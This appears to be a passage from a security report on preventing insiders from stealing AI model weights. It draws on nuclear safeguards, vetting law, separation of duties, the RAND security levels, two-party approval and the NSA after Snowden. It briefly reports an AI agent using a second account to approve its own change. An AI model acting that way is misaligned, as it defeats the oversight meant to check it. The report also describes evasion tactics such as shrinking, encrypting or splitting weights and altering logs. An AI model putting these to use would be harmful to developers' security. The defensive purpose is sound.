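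A developer has to look for an extra copy of the weights or for traces of the copying. A register of authorized copies can help find an extra copy, but only in places the developer can search. Traces of the copying are in the logs, and some platform engineers control those. This makes false records more dangerous than they are at a nuclear site. If a material accountant alters the books, the next measurement could expose him, unless he also takes the measurement, as Smirnov did. If an engineer alters a log, examining the stored weights won't reveal it, so somebody else needs to hold a second record.

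Weights are easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect, because computers count bytes exactly, while some nuclear material gets stuck in pipes. If an engineer is supposed to move 40 weight files of 2 terabytes each, the total should be 80 terabytes, and a careful reviewer can ask about any excess. In practice, failed transfers and repeated reads add some overhead, so reviewers will be tempted to allow for it. A 3% allowance, the same as at Luch, would cover 2.4 extra terabytes on that job, which is more than one complete model.

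### Mass, radiation and file size

Uranium stays radioactive when a thief hides it, so the IAEA recommends radiation detectors at the exits from sensitive areas, with metal detectors beside them to catch any shielding. Searches of people and vehicles serve the same purpose. Luch had none of this, and even a basic detector at the gate might have ended Smirnov's thefts in the first week.

Weights give off nothing that a gate could detect. A 2-terabyte drive can weigh less than a bar of chocolate and looks like any other drive. Searches still make sense for data-centre technicians, who handle the hardware, but most platform engineers work over a network and may never enter the building. The only physical property that can help detect theft by these engineers is the size of the weights. Sending 2 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, which gives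 the developer some time to notice.

File size is a less reliable sign of theft than radiation because a thief can reduce it. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality. The thief can also encrypt the file so that a scanner won't recognize its contents, or send it in pieces. A nuclear thief can remove material in small amounts too, but dividing 1.5 kg of uranium doesn't reduce the total he has to take out.

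Small thefts of nuclear material also add up more readily than small thefts of weights. Smirnov thought that a buyer would have needed several times his 1.5 kg to make a bomb, and the buyer could have obtained the rest from any source. For this reason the IAEA warns that an insider might collect enough low-category material to reach a higher category. Stealing many early checkpoints doesn't get a thief much closer to a finished model. Pieces of the same checkpoint fit together perfectly, but a thief with only two-thirds of it probably can't get much use out of the model.

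The IAEA wants sites to detect a protracted theft of nuclear material before the insider has gathered his target quantity. For weights, this gives the defender until the last pieces leave. But the thief also has plenty of time, because a finished checkpoint stays the same for as long as the developer keeps it, and he can return to it for months.

### Recovery and delay

In several nuclear thefts, the thief still had the material when the police arrived, so it was recovered. In one of Potter and Sokova's cases, thieves took 1.7 kg of enriched uranium from a Russian fuel plant in May 1994, and more than a year later agents arrested three people trying to sell it. In another, about seven months after the theft, a suspect's brother asked a co-worker to help find a buyer, and the co-worker told the authorities. Recovery can fail, as it did in Sukhumi, but discovering a theft late is often still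 useful.

A sting could be worthwhile even though a seized drive may not hold the only copy of the stolen weights. In most of the nuclear diversion cases from 1992 to 1995, the buyers were undercover police or intelligence agents, and an engineer with no black-market contacts might also try to sell to one. Arresting him before a sale might keep the weights from spreading.

Weight theft may also be harder to delay than theft of nuclear material. At a nuclear site, locks, tie-downs and walls slow a thief down so that guards have time to reach him. The IAEA writes that such physical measures may not protect computer systems effectively, because someone with privileged access can attack several separated systems remotely and at the same time. His existing login may also get him past the barriers. For computer systems, the agency therefore emphasizes prevention and, "to a greater extent", detection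 and response.

That order makes sense for a plant's computers, where staff can often stop an attack and repair the damage. For weights, prevention deserves more emphasis than the IAEA gives it, because no response can undo a finished copy. The agency's doubts about delay concern physical barriers, whereas an egress limit delays theft by capping how fast files can leave, which could stretch a transfer from hours to weeks.

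### Which protections transfer

| Nuclear protection | Use against copying of weights |
|---|---|
| Regular measurement of the stock | Fails, because copying doesn't reduce the stock |
| Written authorization before material leaves the vault | Works if someone other than the engineer compares each copy with a request |
| Radiation detectors and searches at exits | Fail against remote copying; monitoring of outgoing data is a partial substitute |
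| Only the minimum amount outside locked storage | Works, by reducing the number of readable copies and the time they stay readable |
| Decoy targets on computer systems | Work, and decoys are cheap because a fake checkpoint can be the same size as a real one |
| Recovery of stolen material | Fails, since nobody can prove that every copy is back |

The two-person rule transfers as well. At a nuclear site, two qualified people watch each other and the material, while two engineers have to examine a command on a screen. Camp thinks such a rule would likely have helped detect or prevent the Podolsk theft, where Smirnov worked alone with the uranium and his colleagues never questioned it. Compartments transfer too, and the Podolsk case shows that the first duties to separate are handling the target and keeping its records.

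Nuclear emergency practice is also worth copying. The IAEA advises sites to assume that someone on the response team could be the adversary. An insider might report a fake emergency to draw people away, or use a drill as cover, so the IAEA also advises searching people who leave during an evacuation, even in a drill. For AI developers, the equivalent emergency is an outage. An on-call engineer may need extra rights to restart servers but rarely needs to send a model outside the company, so the checks on outgoing data should stay on during the repair. If a faulty check is causing the outage, a second person should decide whether to suspend it.

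The agency also recommends investigating small irregularities that seem harmless. An insider may set off an alarm to see how people react, or take one step and wait to see whether anyone notices. At an AI developer, the irregularity might be a blocked transfer of a few gigabytes, or an access request that an engineer withdraws when asked why he needs it. Most such events are accidents, but asking about them politely takes little effort and shows that someone reads the alerts.

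### Vetting people with privileged access

Nuclear sites also investigate the people they trust with material and systems. Before granting access, a site may check an applicant's criminal record, finances, references and work history. The IAEA advises repeating these checks during employment, since debts, grievances and outside pressure can develop after hiring. It also recommends matching the checks to the person's access, so that people who administer networks, arrange remote access to sensitive information or work with nuclear material face more frequent and thorough checks than people in human resources. The first two roles are similar to the infrastructure jobs covered in this report.

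The US regulation *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (eCFR, 10 CFR 73.56) sets detailed rules for people with unescorted access to protected areas. It also covers anyone whose job allows them to take electronic actions, on site or remotely, that could harm the plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness. A platform engineer working from home would be in the second group if the rule applied to AI developers.

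The first investigation covers identity, past employment, credit history, references and criminal record, and includes a psychological assessment. People with unescorted access then need a new criminal and credit check within five years. People in some jobs need these checks within three years and a new psychological assessment within five. This group includes people with administrative control over the plant's digital systems and networks, such as network administrators and IT security staff. It also includes people who can grant others access, the nearest equivalent of an AI developer's identity engineers.

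If a check isn't finished in time, the plant must withdraw the person's access until it is. Supervisors review each person every year, and colleagues are trained to recognise worrying behaviour and must report it. Employees must also report their own arrests and most other serious legal trouble.

These rules guard mainly against sabotage, and nobody can say how many thefts of weights a similar programme would prevent. Smirnov's case is a reason not to expect too much. A background check would have given little reason to single him out, because he had decades of good service and hyperinflation was hurting everybody around him. Baweja and colleagues found that research on deliberate insiders concentrates on the individual and neglects the employer. Drawing on studies of harmful behaviour at work in general, they name abusive leadership, unfair treatment and obstacles that keep people from doing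 their jobs as possible risk factors, all of which an employer can address without investigating anyone's finances.

Under Nevo's illustrative figures, if better vetting halved the chance that each of 50 engineers leaks the weights, from 2% to 1%, the chance of at least one leak would fall from 64% to about 40%. That is a big improvement, and it would be hard to achieve by checking credit reports, but cutting the group to 10 people without extra vetting would reduce the risk more.

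### What a private AI company can lawfully copy

An AI developer doesn't have a nuclear licence, so it can't cite section 73.56 when an employee objects to a check. The IAEA notes that national laws may restrict vetting, so the checks a developer can run depend on where the engineer works.

In the US, a private employer can generally order criminal and credit checks from a screening company if the employee agrees in writing. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the employer must show the employee the report before acting against him because of it. States add their own limits. California bars most employers from using credit reports but exempts some jobs, including certain ones with access to trade secrets. Engineering jobs with access to unreleased weights would probably qualify, though a developer should get legal advice before relying on this. California also makes most employers wait until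 they have made a conditional job offer before asking about criminal convictions, and it restricts their use of arrests that didn't lead to a conviction. A developer that copied the nuclear industry's requirement to report every arrest could therefore run into legal trouble.

Fingerprint checks are harder for AI companies to copy. Nuclear licensees must run a fingerprint-based criminal records check before granting unescorted access, though FindLaw lists exemptions for some visitors, including people who respond to a site emergency. Private companies generally can't obtain the FBI's fingerprint-based records unless a law authorizes it. The usual alternative, a commercial search of court records, can miss some records.

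Psychological testing is probably the part of nuclear personnel screening least suited to AI companies. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer can require a medical examination of a current employee only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and a test designed to find mental disorders usually counts as one. Federal law also keeps most private employers from using lie detectors. Employers generally can't reject people for their national origin, or turn away permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law or government contract requires it. In the European Union, a company can process criminal records only under official control or where a law authorizes it.

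Nuclear plants also share information about people who have lost or been refused access. Someone denied access at one plant can't enter another, even with an escort, until he goes through the full authorization process again. AI developers compete for the same engineers, and sharing lists of those they reject could expose them to antitrust or defamation claims.

A developer that vets its staff should copy the protections nuclear plants give employees, which are easy to adopt. Plants need signed consent before starting a background investigation, and people can see and correct the information. Anyone who loses access has a right to learn the reasons, submit more information and get an impartial internal review. They remain without access during the review, which protects the plant but could be hard on an engineer whose whole job depends on access. A developer could give the engineer other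 work at the same pay in the meantime.

Another part of the rule requires no personal information. Plants must keep a list of the people who can enter each vital area without an escort, limited to those who still need access for their work. A manager who directs their work must reapprove the list at least every 31 days. An AI developer could do the same for everyone with a path to the weights, including the people who run its identity systems and backups. An engineer who moved to another team in March would lose access by the end of April, without anyone judging whether he was trustworthy.

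## Dividing duties so that no one role can take the weights

Reapproving an access list every month removes people who no longer need their rights, but it doesn't help when one job requires too many rights. An engineer who manages the storage, encryption keys, network rules and logs needs access to all of them, so a careful manager would reapprove him every time. To reduce what he could take alone, the developer has to split his duties among several people.

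### Four compartments

The IAEA advises nuclear sites to divide up physical areas, duties, time and information, so that a theft or sabotage will probably require more than any single insider has. Dividing them makes a theft more work. It also makes it likelier that the thief has to do something outside his normal duties, which matters a good deal for platform engineers because copying weights is often part of theirs. At an AI developer, the four compartments might look like this:

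- Area: the training cluster, the storage and the serving machines have separate administrators, and access to one gives no access to the others. The IAEA wants sites to review such rules whenever a process or layout changes, which for a growing developer means at every migration.
- Duties: the engineer who moves checkpoints doesn't hold the keys that decrypt them.
- Time: an engineer can log in to serving machines during his on-call shifts and at no other time.
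- Information: few people know both where the newest model is and what size of transfer sets off an alert. The IAEA wants the tightest protection for information about weaknesses in the security systems themselves.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers many of the same points in its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. Under control AC-5, separation of duties, an organization should identify which duties to split between different people and set access rights to match. NIST adds that staff who administer access rights shouldn't also administer the audit logs. Under control AC-6, least privilege, the organization should give users only the access they need for their assigned tasks. AC-6 also applies to programs that act for a user, so it covers service accounts and AI agents.

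Least privilege limits a person to the access his job needs, while separation of duties limits the access any one job may need. People often treat the two as one control, and the IAEA lists least privilege as a part of separating duties. But a start-up with one platform engineer can follow least privilege and still give him every access right, because his job needs them all.

### Counting the people a theft needs

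Someone stealing weights generally needs a usable copy, a way to get it out of the company's systems, and no record that anyone reads in time to stop the theft. If the weights are encrypted, a usable copy requires both the file and its decryption key. Four rights cover these needs: reading the files, using the keys, changing the network rules, and altering logs or silencing alerts.

Larch, a fictional lab, has 12 platform engineers. All 12 belong to one administrator group, which was the quickest arrangement to set up when there were only three of them. Each can steal the weights alone. On Nevo's illustrative assumption that the company is 98% confident in each person, the chance that at least one of the 12 leaks the weights is about 22%.

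Larch then divides the group into four teams of three. Storage engineers can copy and move encrypted files but can't decrypt them. Key administrators decide which programs may decrypt weights but can't reach the files. Network engineers decide where data may go. The log team keeps the records and alerts, and it reports to the head of security, not the head of platform engineering. A theft now needs at least four people, one from each team.

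If people turn disloyal independently of one another, the chance that all four teams have at least one disloyal member is about 0.001%. That figure is far too low, because thieves recruit each other. Suppose a disloyal engineer has a one in ten chance of recruiting any given colleague. He then has about a 27% chance of recruiting at least one of the three people in another team, and he must do so in three teams. Since the chance that at least one engineer turns disloyal is 22%, the chance of a theft is 22% × 0.27³, or about 0.4%. With these invented figures, the split still lowers the risk about fiftyfold after a generous allowance for collusion. The calculation leaves out the chance that a colleague he approaches reports him.

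The number four is easy to lose through oversights that don't appear on an organization chart:

| Larch's oversight | Effect | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the alerts until the following week | The thief can do without the log team | 3 |
| Storage engineers also run the serving machines, which hold decrypted weights in memory | One storage engineer supplies both file and key | 3 |
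| An engineer moves from storage to keys and keeps his old rights | He supplies both file and key | 3 |
| One engineer can change the deployment program without review, and that program may read weights, decrypt them and send them anywhere | He only needs someone to hide the record | 2 |

If nobody reads the alerts and the storage engineers also run the serving machines, one storage engineer and one network engineer can steal the weights together. A thief who is about to flee and doesn't mind being identified the next day also doesn't need the log team's help, unless someone can act on an alert within hours.

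The engineer who changed teams is probably the most common of these cases. The IAEA wants sites to cancel a person's access when his position ends, not only when he leaves the organization. It also wants them to change the passwords, access codes and encryption keys he knew, which companies easily forget to do when he still works in the same office.

### The administrator who can grant himself the rest

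Two administrators in Larch's IT department run the login system for the whole company. Larch left them out of its count because they never touch a cluster. But they decide which accounts belong to which groups. Either of them could add his own account to the storage, key, network and log groups, so one person could again take the weights alone. By Nevo's figures, the chance that at least one of the two leaks the weights is about 4%, roughly ten times what Larch thought it had achieved.

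Some other rights also undermine the division of duties. Someone who can reset a colleague's login can act as that colleague, and the log will then show the wrong person. A head of platform engineering may have kept administrator rights in every team's systems, just in case. He needs authority over those teams, but not these rights. Without them, he would have to persuade or order several subordinates to help him take the weights, and the team that runs the logs doesn't report to him.

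The IAEA tells nuclear operators to protect the systems that grant access permissions, and the equipment that makes badges, from unauthorized access. It also wants a site's security staff and computer security staff to respond together to unauthorized changes in access rights, because such a change might be preparation for a theft. At many companies, an odd change to an access group would go to the IT help desk as a probable mistake. Larch should treat such a change as an alarm if the group has a path to the weights.

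Changes to permissions therefore need a check by someone outside the team that makes them, and the choice of that person affects how many people a theft requires. If one manager approves every new permission, a login administrator and that manager can steal the weights together. If each team approves new rights to its own system, such as storage or keys, a login administrator gains no advantage from the position and a theft again requires four people. This holds only if login administrators can't switch off the approval rule or reset the approvers' logins. Somebody has to administer that rule too, so developers can require several people to change it, or put some of the controls in hardware that administrators can't override.

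Larch can test whether these measures work. The IAEA recommends inspections and performance tests of access rules. With the head of security's knowledge, a login administrator could try to add himself to the storage group on an ordinary workday. Larch would learn whether the system stopped him and, if it didn't, how long it took anyone to ask him about it.

### Insider measures at the five security levels

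AI developers and governments now discuss the protection of weights using the SL1 to SL5 scale, which comes from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo's team. The team interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies and only two specialized in insider threats. For each level, it named the attackers that a system should withstand and listed the minimum measures it estimated were needed. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. RAND offered the lists as benchmarks, not as a formal standard.

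| Level | Set against | Main measures on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege with a few broad roles, such as engineering and IT; a log of which account accessed the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate efforts | None aimed at insiders, though weights stay on servers and the company prevents or searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central storage locations; no direct read access; caps on the number of people; no permanent access; an insider programme |
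| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Stricter insider programme in two tiers; a wait of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that gives access to weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone; physical protection and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material |

For platform engineers, the important step is from SL2 to SL3. RAND states that SL2 does not cover insiders and that insiders are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL2 allows the whole relevant development team to have access to sensitive systems, so Larch could probably have kept its original 12 administrators and still met the benchmark.

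At SL3, RAND suggests letting no more than 100 people run their own code on the weights in an environment that limits how much data comes out. It suggests letting no more than 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 make copies. Each full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

The cap of 20 reduces the number of possible thieves, but it wouldn't give much protection by itself. With Nevo's 98%, there is a 33% chance that at least one of the 20 is disloyal. The rule that none of them can make a copy alone gives more protection because it increases the number of people a thief needs, as Larch's four-way split also does. RAND leaves most of the detailed division of platform work to the developer. But its SL3 list includes the measures in NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a standard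 for contractors that handle sensitive government information. That standard requires separation of duties and least privilege.

The ban on direct reading is harder to put into practice than the caps. Under SL3, even authorized people work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. A researcher fine-tuning a model would use one function that runs inputs through the model and returns the result, and another that sends corrections back, neither of which returns the weights. RAND warns that a harmless-looking function can still leak them. If a function returns a single weight on request, for example, anybody could call it until they had them all. The security team therefore has to review every function.

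The platform engineers who maintain this software remain a risk. RAND considers changes to the software's code as sensitive as access to the weights, and recommends that at least two people approve each change.

The SL3 insider programme starts with background checks for all employees. People with access to the weights or to any sensitive system also go through extensive screening every six months. By comparison, US nuclear plants repeat criminal and credit checks on network administrators every three years. Credit reports twice a year seem unlikely to add much, and a developer would run into the legal limits on vetting each time. Training staff to report worrying behaviour may be a better use of the money. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of people convicted of taking information, in which somebody had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. In the remaining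 cases, more than 60%, nobody is known to have noticed anything, and the study can't cover people who were never caught.

At SL4, RAND borrows from nuclear security. Everyone with access to the company's internal systems comes under a programme modelled on the US rules for classified information. The few people with direct access to weights come under something like the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. The company also keeps important details of how it protects the weights secret from most of its own staff, which corresponds to the IAEA's information compartment. Guards and digital systems ensure that one or two people cannot physically reach the protected machines without further approval, so in Larch's terms the smallest number for physical access is at least three.

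The experts behind these lists disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number falls to perhaps the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces ease the conflict, because people who can't copy the weights through their tools are less of a risk. This seems right for researchers, but better interfaces do little to restrict the engineers who run the systems behind them, so the low tens seem a more sensible target for those engineers than for the whole company.

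### What later work adds

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a second RAND report, extended the scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress and left the 2024 measures for weights in place. Know-how has its own five levels, so a developer can choose, for instance, the fourth level for its weights and the second for its know-how.

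The report's central principle is compartmentalization: limiting both the number of places that hold a complete insight and the number of people who know all of it. Two of its findings also apply to Larch. Experts rated former employees as a feasible route for attackers of every level, including amateurs, which is another reason to cancel access promptly when people leave. The report also warns that internal AI tools with broad access to a company's code might reveal information to users who have no permission to see it. Such a tool could tell a storage engineer how the alerts work, even if Larch had kept this from him. The remedy is to give the tool no more access than the person using it has.

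Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the measures at the two highest levels to include isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, and some of these measures to need years of preparation. They think protecting know-how, which is spread throughout the company, will conflict more sharply with productivity than protecting weights will. For weights, dividing duties mainly burdens the people who run the servers that hold them.

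In recent work, Pistillo and colleagues call for insider rules to cover AI models, which affects how Larch counts people when it divides duties. Suppose one engineer directs two AI agents, one with storage rights and the other with network rights. Two accounts appear in the log, but one person controls both. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, one agent used a second account to approve its own change. Larch should therefore trace each agent back to the people who can instruct it and count those people.

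### What the split costs

The most immediate drawback is the need for more staff. Round-the-clock cover requires about six people per team, so Larch's four teams would need 24 engineers instead of 12. The extra people would add little risk. With six in each team, the chance that every team has at least one disloyal member is still only about 0.02%, assuming people become disloyal independently of one another.

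Larch can get by with fewer people if it covers only the duties that can't wait until morning. A crashed server needs attention at once, but a new network destination, a change to the key rules or a new permission can nearly always wait. If six storage engineers cover the nights and the other three teams keep three people each, Larch needs 15 people. In a real emergency, the storage engineer on call telephones someone from another team, which shouldn't happen often.

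An AI developer can accept such delays more easily than a nuclear plant can. Where security conflicts with safety, the IAEA wants nuclear operators to minimize the overall risk to workers and the public, which may mean letting someone through a door quickly. An hour's outage of an AI model mostly costs money and annoys customers. At SL5, RAND would have developers follow every security rule even during an outage. Few commercial developers would agree to that, but they could do so for the few rules that guard the weights.

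A very small lab can't fill four teams. If it has four platform engineers, it could split them into two pairs, one holding the files and the keys and the other controlling the network rules and the logs. A theft would then need someone from each pair. If new permissions also require approval from one person in each pair, no engineer can get around the split by using the login system to gain the other pair's rights. With Nevo's figures, the chance of a theft falls from about 8%, when all four hold every right, to about 0.2%, if each engineer decides whether to steal independently of the others. The drawback is that when one engineer is ill or on holiday, the other member of the pair is in charge of half the system alone.

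Research slows down too. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally, need full access to the weights and wouldn't meet SL3. Researchers would have to adapt these tools or work on an isolated network. The security team also has to grow at SL3, to at least two dozen people or 5% of the company, whichever is larger, so a company of 2,000 would need 100 people.

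### Is it practical at a fast-growing lab?

Engineers at a fast-growing developer can fairly object that these divisions suit a company that changes slowly. New data centres open every few months, so access rights change constantly. New staff need access on their first day, and the person who understands the storage system is often the only one who understands its network. Every refused request delays work by hours. Under pressure, people share logins, keep emergency rights after the emergency is over, or leave a spare copy of the weights somewhere convenient. A strict rule that people evade can be worse than a loose one, because the security team is then wrong about who can do what.

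Dividing these duties becomes easier to staff as a company grows. Larch struggles to do it with 12 engineers, but a company with 60 probably already has separate storage and network teams because the work is too much for one group. The larger company mainly has to remove access rights that each team has collected and seldom uses. Most researchers would notice little change if the interfaces they use are good.

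Evasion of these controls is a more serious problem. At SL3, RAND asks developers to enforce their policies through code wherever they can, rather than rely on people to follow instructions. That helps with shared logins and stray copies, which the system can block. It doesn't help when a legitimate request takes two days, because engineers will press their managers for permanent exceptions and often get them. A developer that splits its platform rights should therefore spend money on answering requests within minutes.

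The objection is stronger against SL4 and SL5. Measures that reduce productivity and collaboration were the most controversial among RAND's experts, who disagreed widely about how burdensome or necessary they were. Opinions ranged from SL3 being enough against every attacker to no system being able to seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND generally recommends completing one level before spending on the next. A developer that needs a high level within a few years should still start early on the parts that take longest.

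Splitting control of files, keys, network rules and logs among existing teams is a much smaller change. A lab that can't do it all at once should first split the power to grant permissions, because any other division gives no protection while one administrator can undo it. It should separate control of the logs next, so that nobody who handles the weights also keeps the only record of it.

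## Second-person approval and time-limited access

Even after a developer divides platform rights among several teams, each engineer still holds their share at all hours. A storage engineer can copy checkpoints on a Sunday night even if nobody has asked for a copy. To prevent this, the developer can remove standing access and grant it for one task at a time, after a colleague approves.

### One request, step by step

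In July 2023, Anthropic recommended this arrangement, which it called two-party control, to the whole industry, and compared it to a vault that takes two people with two keys to open. Nobody would have permanent access to the systems that develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Anthropic thought even small labs could do this. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the safeguards Anthropic introduced with the model Claude Opus 4, describes the system Anthropic later built for model weights.

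Suppose a storage engineer has to move 40 checkpoints to a new data centre. He starts with no access to them, and his request has four steps:

1. He proves who he is with a physical security key, a small device that he plugs into his laptop or taps against it.
2. He writes down why he needs access.
3. A second person authorizes the request at the time he makes it.
4. The system lets him in for a limited period and then ends his access automatically.

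The security key stops an outsider who has only stolen a password, but not a disloyal engineer, who has his own key. The written reason is a greater obstacle to him, because he has to give a false reason under his own name and show it to a colleague. If the IAEA is right that a stealthy insider will risk detection but not identification, having to give a written reason could deter some thieves from submitting a request at all.

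Time limits greatly reduce the amount of open access. If 50 engineers each need the weights for four hours a week, permanent rights leave all 50 accounts with access at every moment, while temporary grants leave an average of about 1.2 (50 × 4 hours, divided by the 168 hours in a week). Somebody who took over one engineer's laptop at a random moment would have about a 2% chance of finding the access open.

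Time limits on access do much less to stop the engineer himself, since he can choose when to request access. At one gigabit per second, he could send out a 2-terabyte model in about four and a half hours, so a time limit needs to be combined with an egress limit.

Anthropic's claims for the system are modest. The company said that two-party control makes it less likely that compromising any one account will expose the weights. Everyone who could request access counted as a "sophisticated insider", a group that Anthropic didn't promise to stop in its 2025 standard. The report doesn't specify how long a grant of access lasts or who may act as the second party, and both matter a good deal. In May 2025, Anthropic was also still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

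### Approving the command instead of the person

Google's account of how it protects its production services, last updated in June 2024, describes a system with the same basic parts. An engineer can be eligible for a role without holding its rights. To get them, the engineer gives a business reason and another authorized person approves the request, a rule Google calls multi-party authorization. The grant typically lasts less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing emergency.

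Google also tries to make these grants unnecessary. A grant lets an engineer do anything the role allows, so the approver has to trust him to keep to the stated purpose. Google prefers to put a program called a safe proxy between its engineers and its servers. Its 2020 book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* describes how one works. The engineer sends the proxy a command. The proxy records the request, checks that he belongs to the right group and, if the command is sensitive, waits for approval from someone in a separate group of leads. It then runs the command and returns the result. The servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies.

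In the case of the 40 checkpoints, a proxy would show the approver a command that lists the 40 files and their destination. Copying a 41st file would need another command, whereas a grant would let the engineer copy it under the same permission.

In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of the same book, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues write that a second person can be much more confident about what he is authorizing when the action is narrow. They also recommend replacing free-text reasons with a ticket or case number that software can check. For example, a support worker who opens a customer's payment details has to cite a case that belongs to that customer. A migration ticket that listed the 40 files would let software check a copying command in the same way, so the approver would not have to count the files.

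Google lists several drawbacks of proxies. They take work to build and maintain, and a breakdown can stop administrative work everywhere, so Google runs several copies. A mistake in the rules can let the wrong command through, and an attacker who took over the proxy would hold a central position. An AI developer would need to watch the engineers who run the proxy as closely as the administrators who can grant themselves rights. But Google also estimates that its wider effort to remove direct human access could have prevented or softened about 13% of the outages it evaluated, which may be the better argument to use with engineers who find the proxy annoying.

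Narrow approvals probably suit storage and deployment work better than cluster work. Most Google staff can't type commands directly on a production machine, but a few low-level infrastructure teams can, with a second person's approval, because a fixed set of commands doesn't cover their hardest problems. An AI developer's cluster engineers face much the same problem.

Approving people's access also achieves little if an engineer can quietly change a program that already has access. Google therefore requires peer review of the code and settings behind most of its production software, with exceptions for early-stage work and experiments with no sensitive data. AI research code is often early-stage, but training runs produce weights, so an AI developer would be unwise to apply the early-stage exception to training. Anthropic's 2025 report describes extra reviews for some changes to the code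 around weights and security systems, digital signatures on changes, and named teams that own the critical parts of the code.

### Two people who watch each other

The IAEA recommends constant surveillance whenever anybody is inside the most sensitive areas of a nuclear site, and gives the two-person rule as one way to provide it. Both people must be authorized and trained well enough to recognize an unauthorized act or an incorrect procedure. Each needs an unobstructed view of the other and of the material, and they must be able to report a problem in time for guards to prevent a theft.

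An approver at an AI developer usually meets only the requirement for authorization. The approver reads the engineer's reason for the request, approves it, and goes back to other work. If the engineer then sends the weights somewhere else, the approver doesn't see it and may never find out. The approver also may not know enough about storage systems to judge the request.

Command-by-command approval comes closer to the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, because the second person sees each action before it happens. The nearest equivalent to that rule would be two engineers sharing a screen for the whole session, which doubles the staff time. That seems reasonable for a four-hour move of an unreleased model but would be hard to justify for every server restart.

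The IAEA adds that the rule works only while the two people don't become complacent, for example through long friendship, and asks managers to rotate the pairs where possible. A storage team of six has 15 possible pairs, so rotation is easy, but six people who share a night shift will soon know each other well. An approver from another team would be more independent but would understand the work less well.

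Barrett and colleagues describe the same problem with choosing who audits an administrator's actions. The auditor has to understand the action and ideally why it was needed, so the auditor is usually a teammate or manager and may be a friend. Barrett and colleagues suggest independently auditing all approvals of a certain type, or a percentage of them. A developer could let a teammate approve the request and have the security team check a sample of approvals afterwards.

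### The NSA after Snowden

The best-known attempt to apply a two-person rule to computer administrators followed the leaks by Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered systems for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The US Department of Defense Inspector General reported that an NSA contractor in Hawaii took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013.

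Schneier (2013), in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, quoted a report that the agency's director, Keith Alexander, had responded with a two-person rule. An administrator like Snowden would be able to access or move key information only with another administrator present, and only teams of two could enter the locked server rooms. Alexander said the change would take time because some 15,000 sites needed fixing. According to Fox News' *US defense official*, Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter told a conference that the rule would cover every place where administrators had elevated clearance.

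Little is publicly known about whether the rule prevented any theft. The published audits checked only whether the NSA had put it into practice. The rule was one of 40 measures that the director wanted finished by June 2015. In August 2016 the inspector general reported on seven of them, after auditors visited four sites that weren't chosen at random. The NSA had effectively implemented two measures and partly implemented another two, including two-person access to data centres and machine rooms. It had failed on the other three, which covered monitoring privileged users, reducing their number, and reducing the number of people allowed to move data on removable media. The auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites.

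Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported that the NSA's inspector general still found two-person access not properly implemented, and Defense One (2019) reported the same a year later. Burgess, a former CIA officer who advises organizations on insider risk, found the same weakness in a later inspection report that mentions a deadline of December 2021. After about seven years, the NSA had not fully implemented two-person access, despite a large budget and a very strong motive.

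Second-person approval should be easier for an AI developer to enforce in one respect. The NSA repeatedly failed to enforce it for access to rooms, and fixing that required locks and pairs of people at thousands of sites. Platform engineers mostly work over a network, where a developer can enforce approval in software for all its sites at once.

Snowden may also have relied on his colleagues' goodwill. In *Control & Computer Security*, a conversation between Kelly, a retired FBI agent, and Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, Shlegeris said that Snowden had asked coworkers for their passwords, claiming he needed them for his job. Kelly wouldn't discuss the facts of the case, but he said that sharing a password would no longer be enough, because every classified system now requires another proof of identity. Anthropic's security key has the same effect. But a colleague who would share a password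 to be helpful might approve an access request for the same reason.

### How the size of the pool changes the odds

The NSA also had trouble limiting and counting the people who held these rights. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the agency had cut the number of system administrators after the leaks, but the inspector general found no reduction in the larger group of privileged users. Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler as saying that the agency had no solid documentation of how many privileged users it had.

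The number matters even more with second-person approval than without it. Suppose that each eligible person has a 1% chance of being disloyal. The 1% is invented, and the calculation assumes that each person's loyalty is independent of everyone else's. For a pool of N people who can all request access and approve each other's requests:

Chance of at least one disloyal person = 1 − 0.99^N

Chance of at least two = 1 − 0.99^N − N × 0.01 × 0.99^(N−1)

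| People in the pool | At least one disloyal | At least two disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 15 | 14% | 1.0% |

One disloyal person can carry out a theft alone unless access requires approval, and if approvals always work, that person needs an accomplice. Cutting the pool of people with access from 100 to 20 makes the presence of a single disloyal person about 3.5 times less likely and that of a disloyal pair almost 16 times less likely. The risk from pairs falls more because 100 people form 4,950 possible pairs, while 20 people form 190.

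The technology company Unisys once discovered that it had more than 100 administrators of its Microsoft systems and cut the number to fewer than 15, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013).

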